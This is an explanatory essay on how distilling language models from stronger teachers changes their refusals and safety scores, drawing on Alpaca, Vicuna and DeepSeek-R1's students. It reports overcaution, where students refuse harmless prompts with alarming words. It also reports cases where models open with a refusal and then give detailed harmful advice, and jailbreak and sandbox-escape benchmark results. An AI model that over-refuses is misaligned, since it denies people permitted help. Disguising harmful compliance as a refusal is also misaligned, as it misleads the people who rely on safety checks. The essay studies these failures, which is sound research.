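# What happens to safety behavior when a language model is distilled from a stronger one

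## What distillation is and what can happen to safety behavior

Distillation trains one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, and the aim is usually a student that costs less to run but keeps most of the teacher's skill. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the technique for neural networks generally in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They trained the student on both the correct answers and the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the possible answers, which they called soft targets.

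The student usually starts from an existing checkpoint, called the starting model. This may be a pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text, or an assistant already trained to decline harmful requests. Further training can damage an assistant's refusals. A pretrained model has few or none, so most of the refusals it ends up with must come from the distillation data.

Developers routinely distill models, often from their own. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists uses that include making smaller versions of flagship models and versions for special fields such as the life sciences. *The distillation panic*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects by a researcher at the institute Ai2, describes the method as an industry standard. According to the essay, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models derive largely from Chinese open-weight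 models, and Ai2's own Olmo models derive from a mix of open and closed ones. The essay also quotes Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had "partly" distilled from OpenAI.

### Three ways to distill

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the context $c$, which is the prompt plus the answer so far. Let $q(a \mid c)$ be the teacher's probability for token $a$, and $p(a \mid c)$ the student's.

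Response-based distillation needs only the teacher's text. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, saves the written answers and fine-tunes the student to predict them. For a teacher answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid c_t),$$

so the student pays more for each token that it had considered unlikely. The ChatGPT imitation models of 2023 came from this procedure, and so did the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1.

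Logit distillation uses the teacher's probability for every possible next token. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.) The loss at each position is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, and Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split it into two parts:

$$-\sum_a q(a \mid c) \log p(a \mid c) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p).$$

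The entropy $H(q)$ measures how spread out the teacher's own choices are. Training the student cannot change it, so lowering the cross-entropy means lowering the remaining part, the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Swapping the two models gives the reverse KL:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_a q(a \mid c) \log \frac{q(a \mid c)}{p(a \mid c)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_a p(a \mid c) \log \frac{p(a \mid c)}{q(a \mid c)}$$

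Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student and teacher agree exactly, but they penalize different disagreements most heavily. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the penalty is large when the student rarely produces tokens that the teacher often produces. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so the penalty is large when the student often produces tokens that the teacher almost never would.

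Suppose a user asks for something harmful and the answer can start with one of three tokens: "Sorry" (a plain refusal), "While" (a cautious discussion) or "Sure" (compliance). The example below compares an invented teacher with two imperfect students, and all logarithms are natural.

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| "While" | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
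| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Cross-entropy with teacher | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Student A is the better copy by forward KL, although it opens with "Sure" twenty times as often as the teacher. That token barely affects the forward sum because the teacher hardly ever uses it. It adds 0.60 to the reverse sum, which is more than A's total because the other two terms are negative. Student B scores better on reverse KL and is safer on this prompt, but it almost never gives the cautious discussion that the teacher chose 39% of the time. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes the same tradeoff in general terms. A small student trained with forward KL may assign probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, while reverse KL tends to give better but less varied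 text. A student with enough capacity to match the teacher exactly would avoid this tradeoff.

Training on text sampled from the teacher also optimizes the forward objective, but with more noise. Student A's loss on the first token is 0.80 if the teacher's answer opens with "Sorry" and 1.05 if it opens with "While". Over many sampled answers, the average approaches the 0.90 in the table. Developers also combine losses. For example, *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) gave equal weight to ordinary cross-entropy on reference answers and to forward KL from the teacher.

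On-policy distillation changes whose text the student trains on. In the two procedures above the text usually comes from the teacher or from a fixed dataset, which makes them off-policy. The student then learns in contexts that a competent writer produced, and at use it has to continue from its own mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning: a small error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's contexts can grow into a total cost of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps. On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write the answer $\hat{y}$ itself. The teacher then supplies its probabilities at every position of that answer, and training lowers

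$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p}\left[\sum_t D\big(q(\cdot \mid \hat{c}_t),\, p(\cdot \mid \hat{c}_t)\big)\right],$$

where $\hat{c}_t$ is the prompt plus the student's own words so far. $D$ can be either KL divergence. Agarwal and colleagues treat the two choices as separate dials, with one setting for the divergence and another, between 0 and 1, for the fraction of student-written text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares off-policy training to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy training to having a coach grade each of your own moves. In one example, a student answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalized the phrases that began the wrong line of thought but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from what came before. On-policy distillation also takes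 little compute. The company cites results from Qwen3's developers, who reached 74.4% on a mathematics test with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using the method or something close to it.

Some versions of reverse-KL distillation score only the tokens the student sampled. Song and Zheng point out that a token the teacher prefers then gets little direct correction if the student gives it almost no probability. This matters for refusals because a student that almost never opens with "Sorry" gets little direct push toward doing so, which is one reason developers often fine-tune the student on teacher text first.

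A proprietary teacher usually allows only response-based distillation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) explains that a service such as GPT-5 returns text but keeps its probabilities and internal states private, and that mismatched vocabularies make probabilities hard to compare even when they are available. Some services reveal a little more. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page offers log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens per position, though support varies by model. These cover only a small part of the vocabulary, and they apply to text the OpenAI model wrote, whereas on-policy distillation needs scores for text the student wrote. Reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, are even harder to get. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers can see a summary but never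 the raw trace. Contracts can also restrict distillation. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, for example, forbid using the service to train competing models.

Ye and colleagues partly worked around the missing probabilities by training a second network to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's. They rewarded the student for answers that this network misclassified as the teacher's. But *SODA* (2026) confirms that most developers just fine-tune on the teacher's text.

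### Refusals and how researchers count them

Pretraining doesn't specifically teach a model to refuse requests, so developers train refusal afterwards. The simplest method is to mix harmful prompts paired with polite refusals into the fine-tuning data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Federico Bianchi and colleagues in which making such pairs about 5% of the data was often enough for the model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. Other developers add written reasoning that justifies each decision, or use preference optimization, which trains the model on a better and a worse answer to the same prompt to make the better one more likely. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting safety behavior as potentially shallow, because a comparatively small dataset makes only modest changes to the weights, and later training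 on unrelated material can overwrite them.

Two error rates measure how well the distilled model has learned when to refuse. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines, often because they contain an alarming word, as in how to "kill" a frozen computer process. HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT are benchmarks of harmful prompts, while XSTest and OR-Bench include harmless prompts that look risky.

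How rarely a model refuses harmless prompts does not predict how rarely it gives unsafe answers to toxic ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both rates in 21 open-weight models and found a correlation of −0.03. On OR-Bench, Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. Reporting only how often a distilled model refuses therefore leaves out most of the information.

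Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Searching for phrases like "I cannot" is quick, but it misses partial help and answers that open with a warning and then comply. It also handles boundary refusals badly, which are safe but nuanced answers that discuss a sensitive subject instead of plainly declining. So researchers increasingly give the prompt and answer to another language model to label. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.1 to determine whether each refusal was unwarranted. Model judges are also imperfect. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges from different model families, the over-refusal rates held steady, but the verdicts on harmful compliance, the measure people care about most, varied substantially.

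In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach three raw models to refuse. They measured ASR with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and counted over-refusals by phrase matching. Plain fine-tuning on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts cut the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT from 65.5% to 34.3%, but raised over-refusal on XSTest from 6.0% to 59.6%. Preference optimization did better on both measures, with an ASR of 1.2% and over-refusal of 34.4%. The 34.3% ASR is not directly comparable with the lower figure from Bianchi and colleagues, because this version of StrongREJECT included role play and simple ciphers as well as direct requests.

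The choice of benchmark affects the measured attack success rate (ASR) about as much as the training does. One preference-trained Llama had an ASR of 1.2% on StrongREJECT and 21.8% on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts. Models also differ before any safety training. On StrongREJECT, Qwen3-8B started at 33.3% and Gemma-2-9B at 72.1%. A student's ASR after distillation therefore means little unless its starting model was tested on the same prompts with the same judge.

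### Four outcomes

A behavior can be *copied from the teacher*, whether it is good or bad. Suppose a teacher declines every question about picking locks, even from locksmiths, while the starting model answered such questions. After training on 20,000 of the teacher's answers, some of them about locks, the student also refuses to answer locksmiths.

Distillation can weaken safety behavior the student already had. Suppose a company takes an assistant that refuses 95 of 100 harmful test requests and trains it on a larger model's answers about recipes and spreadsheet formulas. The training data contain nothing harmful, and the larger model would refuse 98 of the same 100 requests, but after training the student refuses only 70. Budathoki and colleagues report real losses of this kind in three model families.

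Sometimes a behavior *fails to transfer*. Suppose the starting model is a raw one that writes phishing emails on request, and the training set includes 200 of the teacher's refusals to do so. The student learns to refuse the direct request, but it still writes the email when asked for it as a prop in a screenplay, which the teacher would have declined. This looks like erosion but needs a different repair. Testing the starting model distinguishes the two. In this example, the starting model already wrote phishing emails before distillation, so the student did not lose a refusal.

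Finally, *a flaw can come back from the starting model*. For example, a raw model might readily produce insults about one ethnic group. Its developer distills a courteous teacher into it using English conversations, and the insults disappear from every English test. Then a customer writes in Portuguese and gets an insult in reply. The teacher never produced such insults, and searching the distillation data would not turn any up, because the model had the habit before distillation began.

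## Deciding what to copy: the ChatGPT imitation models

In early 2023 several academic groups tried to build cheap, open alternatives to ChatGPT by imitation fine-tuning, which is response-based distillation from a proprietary model. The students learned much of ChatGPT's style, including some of its refusals, but much less of its knowledge.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

Stanford released Alpaca on March 13, 2023. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate more, producing 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a raw pretrained model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, for three hours on eight GPUs, which cost less than $100. Five student authors compared the answers of Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost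 89.

The Alpaca team wrote that they had "not designed adequate safety measures" and that the model was not ready for general use. They had seen it produce toxic text, stereotypes and false claims. They screened the public demo's outputs with OpenAI's moderation service, but later shut the demo down, partly because the filters were inadequate. The filters were separate from the model, so anyone who followed the published recipe would get a student model without them.

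Vicuna followed on March 30. According to the announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), its academic developers fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT chats. Training the 13B version took a day on eight GPUs and cost about $300. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. A note to the headline claim of "90%* ChatGPT quality" called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The developers admitted they had not done enough to ensure safety, and they too put OpenAI's moderation filter in front of their demo.

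Neither announcement describes any refusal training, so a student trained from a raw model had to learn most of its refusals from the teacher's answers. The two datasets probably differed a lot in how many refusals they contained. ShareGPT included whatever people had asked ChatGPT, including requests it declined, whereas Alpaca's instructions were generated from 175 ordinary tasks.

### Style without knowledge

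Both teams had judged their students mainly by which answer looked better. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues checked whether that kind of judgment could be trusted. They trained GPT-2 (1.5B parameters), LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B to imitate ChatGPT, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of its output. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT dialogues, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

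In the first results, about 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. Three workers judged each prompt. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. More imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but starting with a larger model continued to help.

Tests with right answers gave different results. Broad imitation did not improve the students on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects), HumanEval (a set of programming problems) or Natural Questions (a test of factual knowledge), and it sometimes made them worse. In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. The student's answer has the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content is completely wrong.

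The researchers also measured how closely the students' style matched ChatGPT's. They compared each student answer with one from ChatGPT, then compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt to get a rough ceiling.

| | Raw LLaMA | Student, 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
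| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Tone took especially little data to copy, having already reached 99% after 20 million tokens, the smallest amount in this comparison. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can see the list and the confident tone but can't easily see the errors. GPT-4 showed the same trends as the crowd workers when it acted as judge, which casts doubt on Vicuna's 92%. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, found another problem with GPT-4's preferences. Across their 13B students, GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in the answers.

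Copying ChatGPT on a narrower task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT a few sample questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and had it write 6,000 more. They then trained student models on this set and tested them on the real Natural Questions benchmark.

| Natural Questions score | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
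| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted data closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA 13B and its teacher. Some of that gain may come from format rather than knowledge, because the benchmark counts exact matches with a short reference answer and the targeted examples taught the student to answer in a few words. Broad imitation taught it to write conversational paragraphs, which could explain part of the fall from 20 to 15. Gudibande and colleagues also suspected a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

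The claim that imitation copies only style was also too strong. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B separately on each of 12 datasets, and the results differed widely. Training on ShareGPT raised its score on grade-school mathematics from 14.5 to 27.0 and its coding score from 28.6 to 34.1, but lowered its score on questions in other languages from 43.2 to 30.5. ChatGPT scored 76.0 on the same mathematics test, so most of the gap remained. Still, the mathematics gain is hard to attribute to style, because every prompt included eight worked examples.

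These results suggest that someone planning a distillation should list the skills the student needs, collect teacher answers that exercise each one, and test each with questions that have right answers. Preference ratings are useful for checking tone and readability, but they shouldn't be the test of whether the student has learned those skills.

### Refusals came with the style

Gudibande and colleagues also found, in a result that got much less attention, that their students were significantly less toxic than raw LLaMA, and that toxicity fell further with more imitation data. They measured this with RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of text openings that tests how readily a model produces toxic language. They attributed the drop to the students learning to abstain as ChatGPT does, and concluded that a developer with a strong starting model could get this behavior by imitation, without paying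 for expensive human-written examples.

An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the text and did not count refusals, so a student that had merely become more polite would also have scored better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about toxic language than about whether the student refuses dangerous requests.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues ran a more informative comparison, in which they varied only the training data. They used the ToxiGen benchmark to prompt their students to produce hateful text about different groups. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs for some of their datasets.

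| Training data | Who wrote the answers | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| Code-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 84.3 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 77.2 | 41.2 |
| Open Assistant | People | 39.2 | 5.2 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other models | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The most useful comparison is between Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca. Both have 52,002 examples with instructions from text-davinci-003, but in GPT4-Alpaca the answers come from GPT-4. The 7B student's toxic outputs fell from 63.2% to 3.9% when it was trained on GPT-4's answers. This suggests that the choice of teacher can make a large difference, although GPT-4's answers were also about two and a half times as long, which may explain part of the drop.

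However, a student can still be unsafe when its teacher refuses harmful requests. ChatGPT wrote the answers in Baize and many of those in ShareGPT, yet the 7B student trained on Baize produced toxic text 77.2% of the time. A dataset includes a teacher's refusals only if someone gave the teacher prompts it refuses. Code-Alpaca, which consists of programming tasks, had almost no effect on the 7B model and made the 13B model worse.

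Several students also produced toxic text less often than ChatGPT (27.7% of the time) and GPT-4 (10.6%). Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspected that the students had overfitted to refusal and declined anything moderately toxic, while the GPT models weighed harm against helpfulness. ToxiGen could not test this, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on it. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, their larger models produced more correct facts, but they also hedged and declined to give informative answers more often.

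Refusals in a dataset are also easy to find and delete, and some builders removed them before training and got students that refused less.

### Knowing when to refuse

If refusal is part of a teacher's style, and style is easy to copy, then refusal should be easy to copy too. The superficial alignment hypothesis, a popular theory at the time, also suggested this. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people.

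Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the idea one token at a time. They had a trained assistant write an answer, then gave the raw version of the same model the answer up to each point and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the raw model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2%. They also compared raw Llama-2 with Vicuna-7B, and Mistral with its instruction-tuned version. In all three pairs, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and the differences were largest near the start of the answer.

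So a raw model that has begun "I cannot" can mostly finish the refusal by itself, which means that teaching the wording of refusals takes little training. But the number of tokens is a poor measure of how hard it is to choose the right opening. "Sorry" and "Sure" differ by one token, and choosing correctly between them can require understanding the whole request.

The LIMA experiment gives an early hint of this difficulty. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, of which just 13 involved toxic or malicious requests. People wrote the refusals, so this was not distillation, but it shows what very few examples can do. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 18 of the 20 without malicious intent but only 6 of the 10 with it. The sample is small, but the model was more likely to fail when the malicious intent was implicit, and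 recognizing the harm took more than noticing an alarming word.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, studied more directly what happens when a model copies refusals. They trained LLaMA 7B on 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca's data, then read its answers to 50 malicious instructions and judged 44 answers unsafe. They then added 100 to 2,000 examples in which GPT-3.5-turbo responded safely to harmful requests, mostly by refusing. With 500 to 1,000 of these, harmful answers fell substantially and scores on ordinary benchmarks held steady.

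The same experiments also showed that safety training could generalize narrowly. A student trained on refusals to questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", still followed harmful instructions more often than one trained on refusals to instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house," although the two requests differ only in grammar. Models also disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for an opinion but wrote an argument for it when told to. Even the student trained without any safety data gave safe answers to the opinion questions.

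Adding more refusals did not fix this, and it made the student overcautious. With 2,000 safety examples, the student gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, including questions like "Where can I shoot a photo?" It seems to have learned partly from surface features such as the word "shoot". If so, relying on these features can make a student both miss harmful requests in unfamiliar forms and refuse harmless ones that resemble the requests it was trained to refuse.

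Vicuna avoided harmful replies fairly well on simple requests. In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave six models 939 questions that a responsible model should not simply answer, and had people label the replies. Vicuna-7B gave 52 harmful replies (5.5%), compared with 14 from ChatGPT and 3 from Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained for safety. About half of Vicuna's harmful replies leaked or guessed at private information. The test did not include raw LLaMA, so it can't show exactly how much of Vicuna's caution came from ChatGPT's answers.

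Vicuna and another open model, ChatGLM2, sometimes began by saying that an AI language model could not help, or that insulting people is never a good idea, but then gave detailed harmful advice. Checking replies only for refusal phrases would miss that advice. The test prompts for a distilled model should include both harmful requests phrased unlike those in the training data and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

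*When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) later found that fine-tuning models on data in a particular style made them more vulnerable to harmful requests written in that style. Adding a small amount of safety data with the same mix of styles as the fine-tuning data reduced the risk. Like the question-and-instruction result from Bianchi and colleagues, this suggests that copied refusals work best on requests that look like the ones the teacher refused.

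### Copying the teacher's name

ChatGPT's answers also contained descriptions of ChatGPT. A student trained on replies beginning "As an AI language model" learns the phrase, and it can learn the teacher's name and maker in the same way. The Vicuna team warned in its announcement that Vicuna might have trouble "accurately identifying itself".

The problem has persisted. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed to come from a different developer, most often OpenAI. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rate, 7 of 27.

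A model that gives the wrong name for itself was not necessarily distilled from the model it names. Google's Gemini-Pro, for example, claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin, and GPT-4 called itself GPT-3. Ordinary web text now contains many ChatGPT conversations, so a model can pick up the name without anyone having distilled ChatGPT. Li and colleagues found that models with confused identities wrote quite differently from the models they claimed to be, and concluded that the cause was hallucination. This is good evidence against simple relabeling, where a company puts its own name on someone else's model, but weaker evidence against distillation, because a student trained partly on another model's answers could still write differently overall.

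The remedy is fairly simple for a developer. Li and colleagues point out that a model has no built-in knowledge of what it is, so the developer has to supply it in training. To do this, the developer searches the teacher's answers for names and company policies, removes or replaces them, and adds examples that give the student's real identity. Asking the student what it is in several languages afterwards can catch mistakes like Gemini-Pro's, which appeared in Chinese.

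### What reasoning distillation changed

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation was a "false promise" as a way to catch up with proprietary models, and that open developers should work on better starting models instead. They acknowledged that they might be wrong, because they had used only supervised training on the teacher's outputs and only simple ways of collecting those outputs.

Later developers collected reasoning traces as well as final answers. *TraceForge* (2026) follows this approach from Distilling Step-by-Step, which trained small task-specific models on a teacher's written rationales, through Orca, which learned from larger models' explanations, to DeepSeek-R1's distilled models. Students trained this way seem to copy more than style. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), distilled reasoning models averaged 90.0% accuracy across six reasoning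 tasks and 67.1% on the hardest.

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) also provides some evidence from inside the models. It identified features associated with self-reflection and checking calculations. Distilled models had some reasoning features of their own, which the researchers could use to push a model toward overthinking or more incisive reasoning. A student that had only learned to write "let me check that" would be less likely to have such features, though their presence doesn't prove that the checking is sound.

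As a general verdict on distillation, the pessimism of 2023 was therefore wrong about reasoning. Two of the paper's narrower findings are more consistent with later results: targeted imitation can work, as it did on Natural Questions, and a stronger starting model helps. Reasoning distillation is a form of targeted imitation, and it uses starting models far stronger than the original LLaMA. Its success doesn't show that a modest set of teacher answers can give a small student the teacher's broad factual knowledge.

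Distilled models still mimic their teachers. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes smaller students that copied a teacher's long, reflective style of reasoning, then repeated themselves or kept reconsidering without ever giving an answer. *ReJump* (2025) found that students inherit habits such as exploring alternatives and overthinking. These habits helped on Game of 24, a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations, but a distilled model could do worse on the mathematics test MATH-500 than it did before distillation.

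## Setting the baseline: DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, along with six smaller student models built on Qwen and Llama. Anyone can download the teacher, the students and the models they were built on, so outside researchers have been able to test how distillation affected safety. One study found a student less safe after distillation on four benchmarks, while another found that most of the students gave fewer harmful answers than the models it compared them with. The results differ partly because the studies used different tests and partly because they chose different models as the baseline.

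### How DeepSeek made the students

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek made the training data. DeepSeek fine-tuned its pretrained model, V3-Base, on a few thousand readable reasoning examples, then trained it by reinforcement learning, mainly on problems whose answers a program could check. It used the resulting checkpoint to generate several answers to each of a large set of reasoning prompts. It kept only the correct answers and discarded those whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read, which left about 600,000 examples. It then added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many of them reused from the training data of V3, its ordinary chat model.

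| Domain | Examples | Average tokens per example | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

DeepSeek then gave each student two or three passes of supervised training on this set. It did not use reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected that adding it would raise their scores considerably.

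Any refusals in the data would most likely be among the general examples, which make up 22% of the set but only about 6% of its tokens. Guo and colleagues mention creative writing, role play and questions about the model itself, but not harmful requests, and they don't report how many refusals the students were trained on.

DeepSeek did most of R1's safety training after collecting the 800,000 examples it used to train the distilled models. To make R1, it trained V3-Base on the same examples and then ran a second round of reinforcement learning. The last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps included rewards for helpful and harmless answers. The safety rewards came from a model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. The distilled models did not go through this second round. The reasoning traces they were trained on also came from a checkpoint that predated it, although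 DeepSeek's paper elsewhere describes the data as "generated with DeepSeek-R1". The released R1's safety scores are therefore only a rough guide to how safe that checkpoint was.

The students also started from different kinds of model.

| Student | Starting model | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Raw |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Raw |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Raw |
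| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Raw |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Raw |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruct |

Only the 70B student began as an instruct model, meaning one that its maker has already trained to follow instructions and, usually, to decline harmful ones. DeepSeek tested R1's safety at length but reported the students' scores only on mathematics, science and programming.

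### Why the starting model decides the comparison

Meta publishes Llama 3.1 8B in a raw version and an instruct version, and DeepSeek started from the raw one. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues described earlier, the raw version gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the StrongREJECT prompts. Suppose, using invented figures, that on the same test the R1 student gives harmful answers to 40% and Meta's instruct version to 5%. The student would then be about 25 points safer than the raw model it started from, presumably because it picked up some refusals from the data. Comparing it with the instruct version would wrongly suggest that distillation had made it 35 points less safe, when the student never had the instruct version's refusals.

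A student that starts as a base model has little refusal behavior to protect, so the developer needs to put more refusals into the training data. A developer who thinks that training destroyed the student's refusals will instead look for gentler training or a way to protect certain weights.

Comparing a student with its instruct sibling is useful for deciding whether to deploy the R1 student or the version that Meta or Qwen's developers trained, but it can't show what distillation did to the model.

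It is easy to misidentify the checkpoint a student was trained from. NVIDIA's catalog page for R1-Distill-Llama-8B gives its base model as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which contradicts DeepSeek's own table. The student's name doesn't specify the checkpoint, and the term "base model" is ambiguous, because some people use it for a raw pretrained model and others for whatever checkpoint the training started from. A developer should record the exact checkpoint in the student's documentation, and a tester should look it up rather than infer it from the name.

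### Llama 3.3 70B before and after

Of the six students, only the 70B model lets us test whether distillation from R1 made an existing assistant less safe. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four sets of harmful tasks. AirBench has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The MITRE set contains requests for help with 377 cyberattack techniques. The code interpreter set has 500 prompts designed to make the model run malicious code or break out of its sandbox. In the phishing test, the model holds 200 conversations with a simulated victim, and a conversation counts as safe only if the model never attempts the attack. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the table shows the percentage it rated safe.

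| | AirBench | MITRE | Code interpreter | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (starting model) | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 4.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (student) | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 |

The student scored lower than its starting model on all four tests, but some of the drops are stronger evidence than others. The 27-point drop on the code interpreter set is large, and the 7-point drop on AirBench is convincing because the set is so big. On MITRE the difference is about 18 prompts out of 377, which could be due to chance. The phishing score could hardly fall, because Llama itself behaved safely in only 8 of the 200 conversations.

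On AirBench and the code interpreter set, the student was less safe than both its starting model and R1. If it had only moved toward R1's behavior, it should have ended up between the two. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning undid some of Llama's own safety training, which can happen even when the training data are harmless. The results fit that explanation but don't quite establish it, because the earlier R1 checkpoint that generated the traces may have been less safe than the released R1.

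The o3-mini scores show that a reasoning model can refuse most of these requests. They are less useful as a baseline for the student because OpenAI trained o3-mini differently and doesn't fully disclose the model's other safeguards.

The student was safer than Llama on some measures. Within AirBench, it was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity, although it was more than 20 points worse on categories such as security risks and operational misuse. On WildGuard, a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into answering), the ASR fell from 82.1% for Llama to 74.6% for the student. The paper's results therefore don't fully support its conclusion that distillation harmed safety "consistently in all the safety tests".

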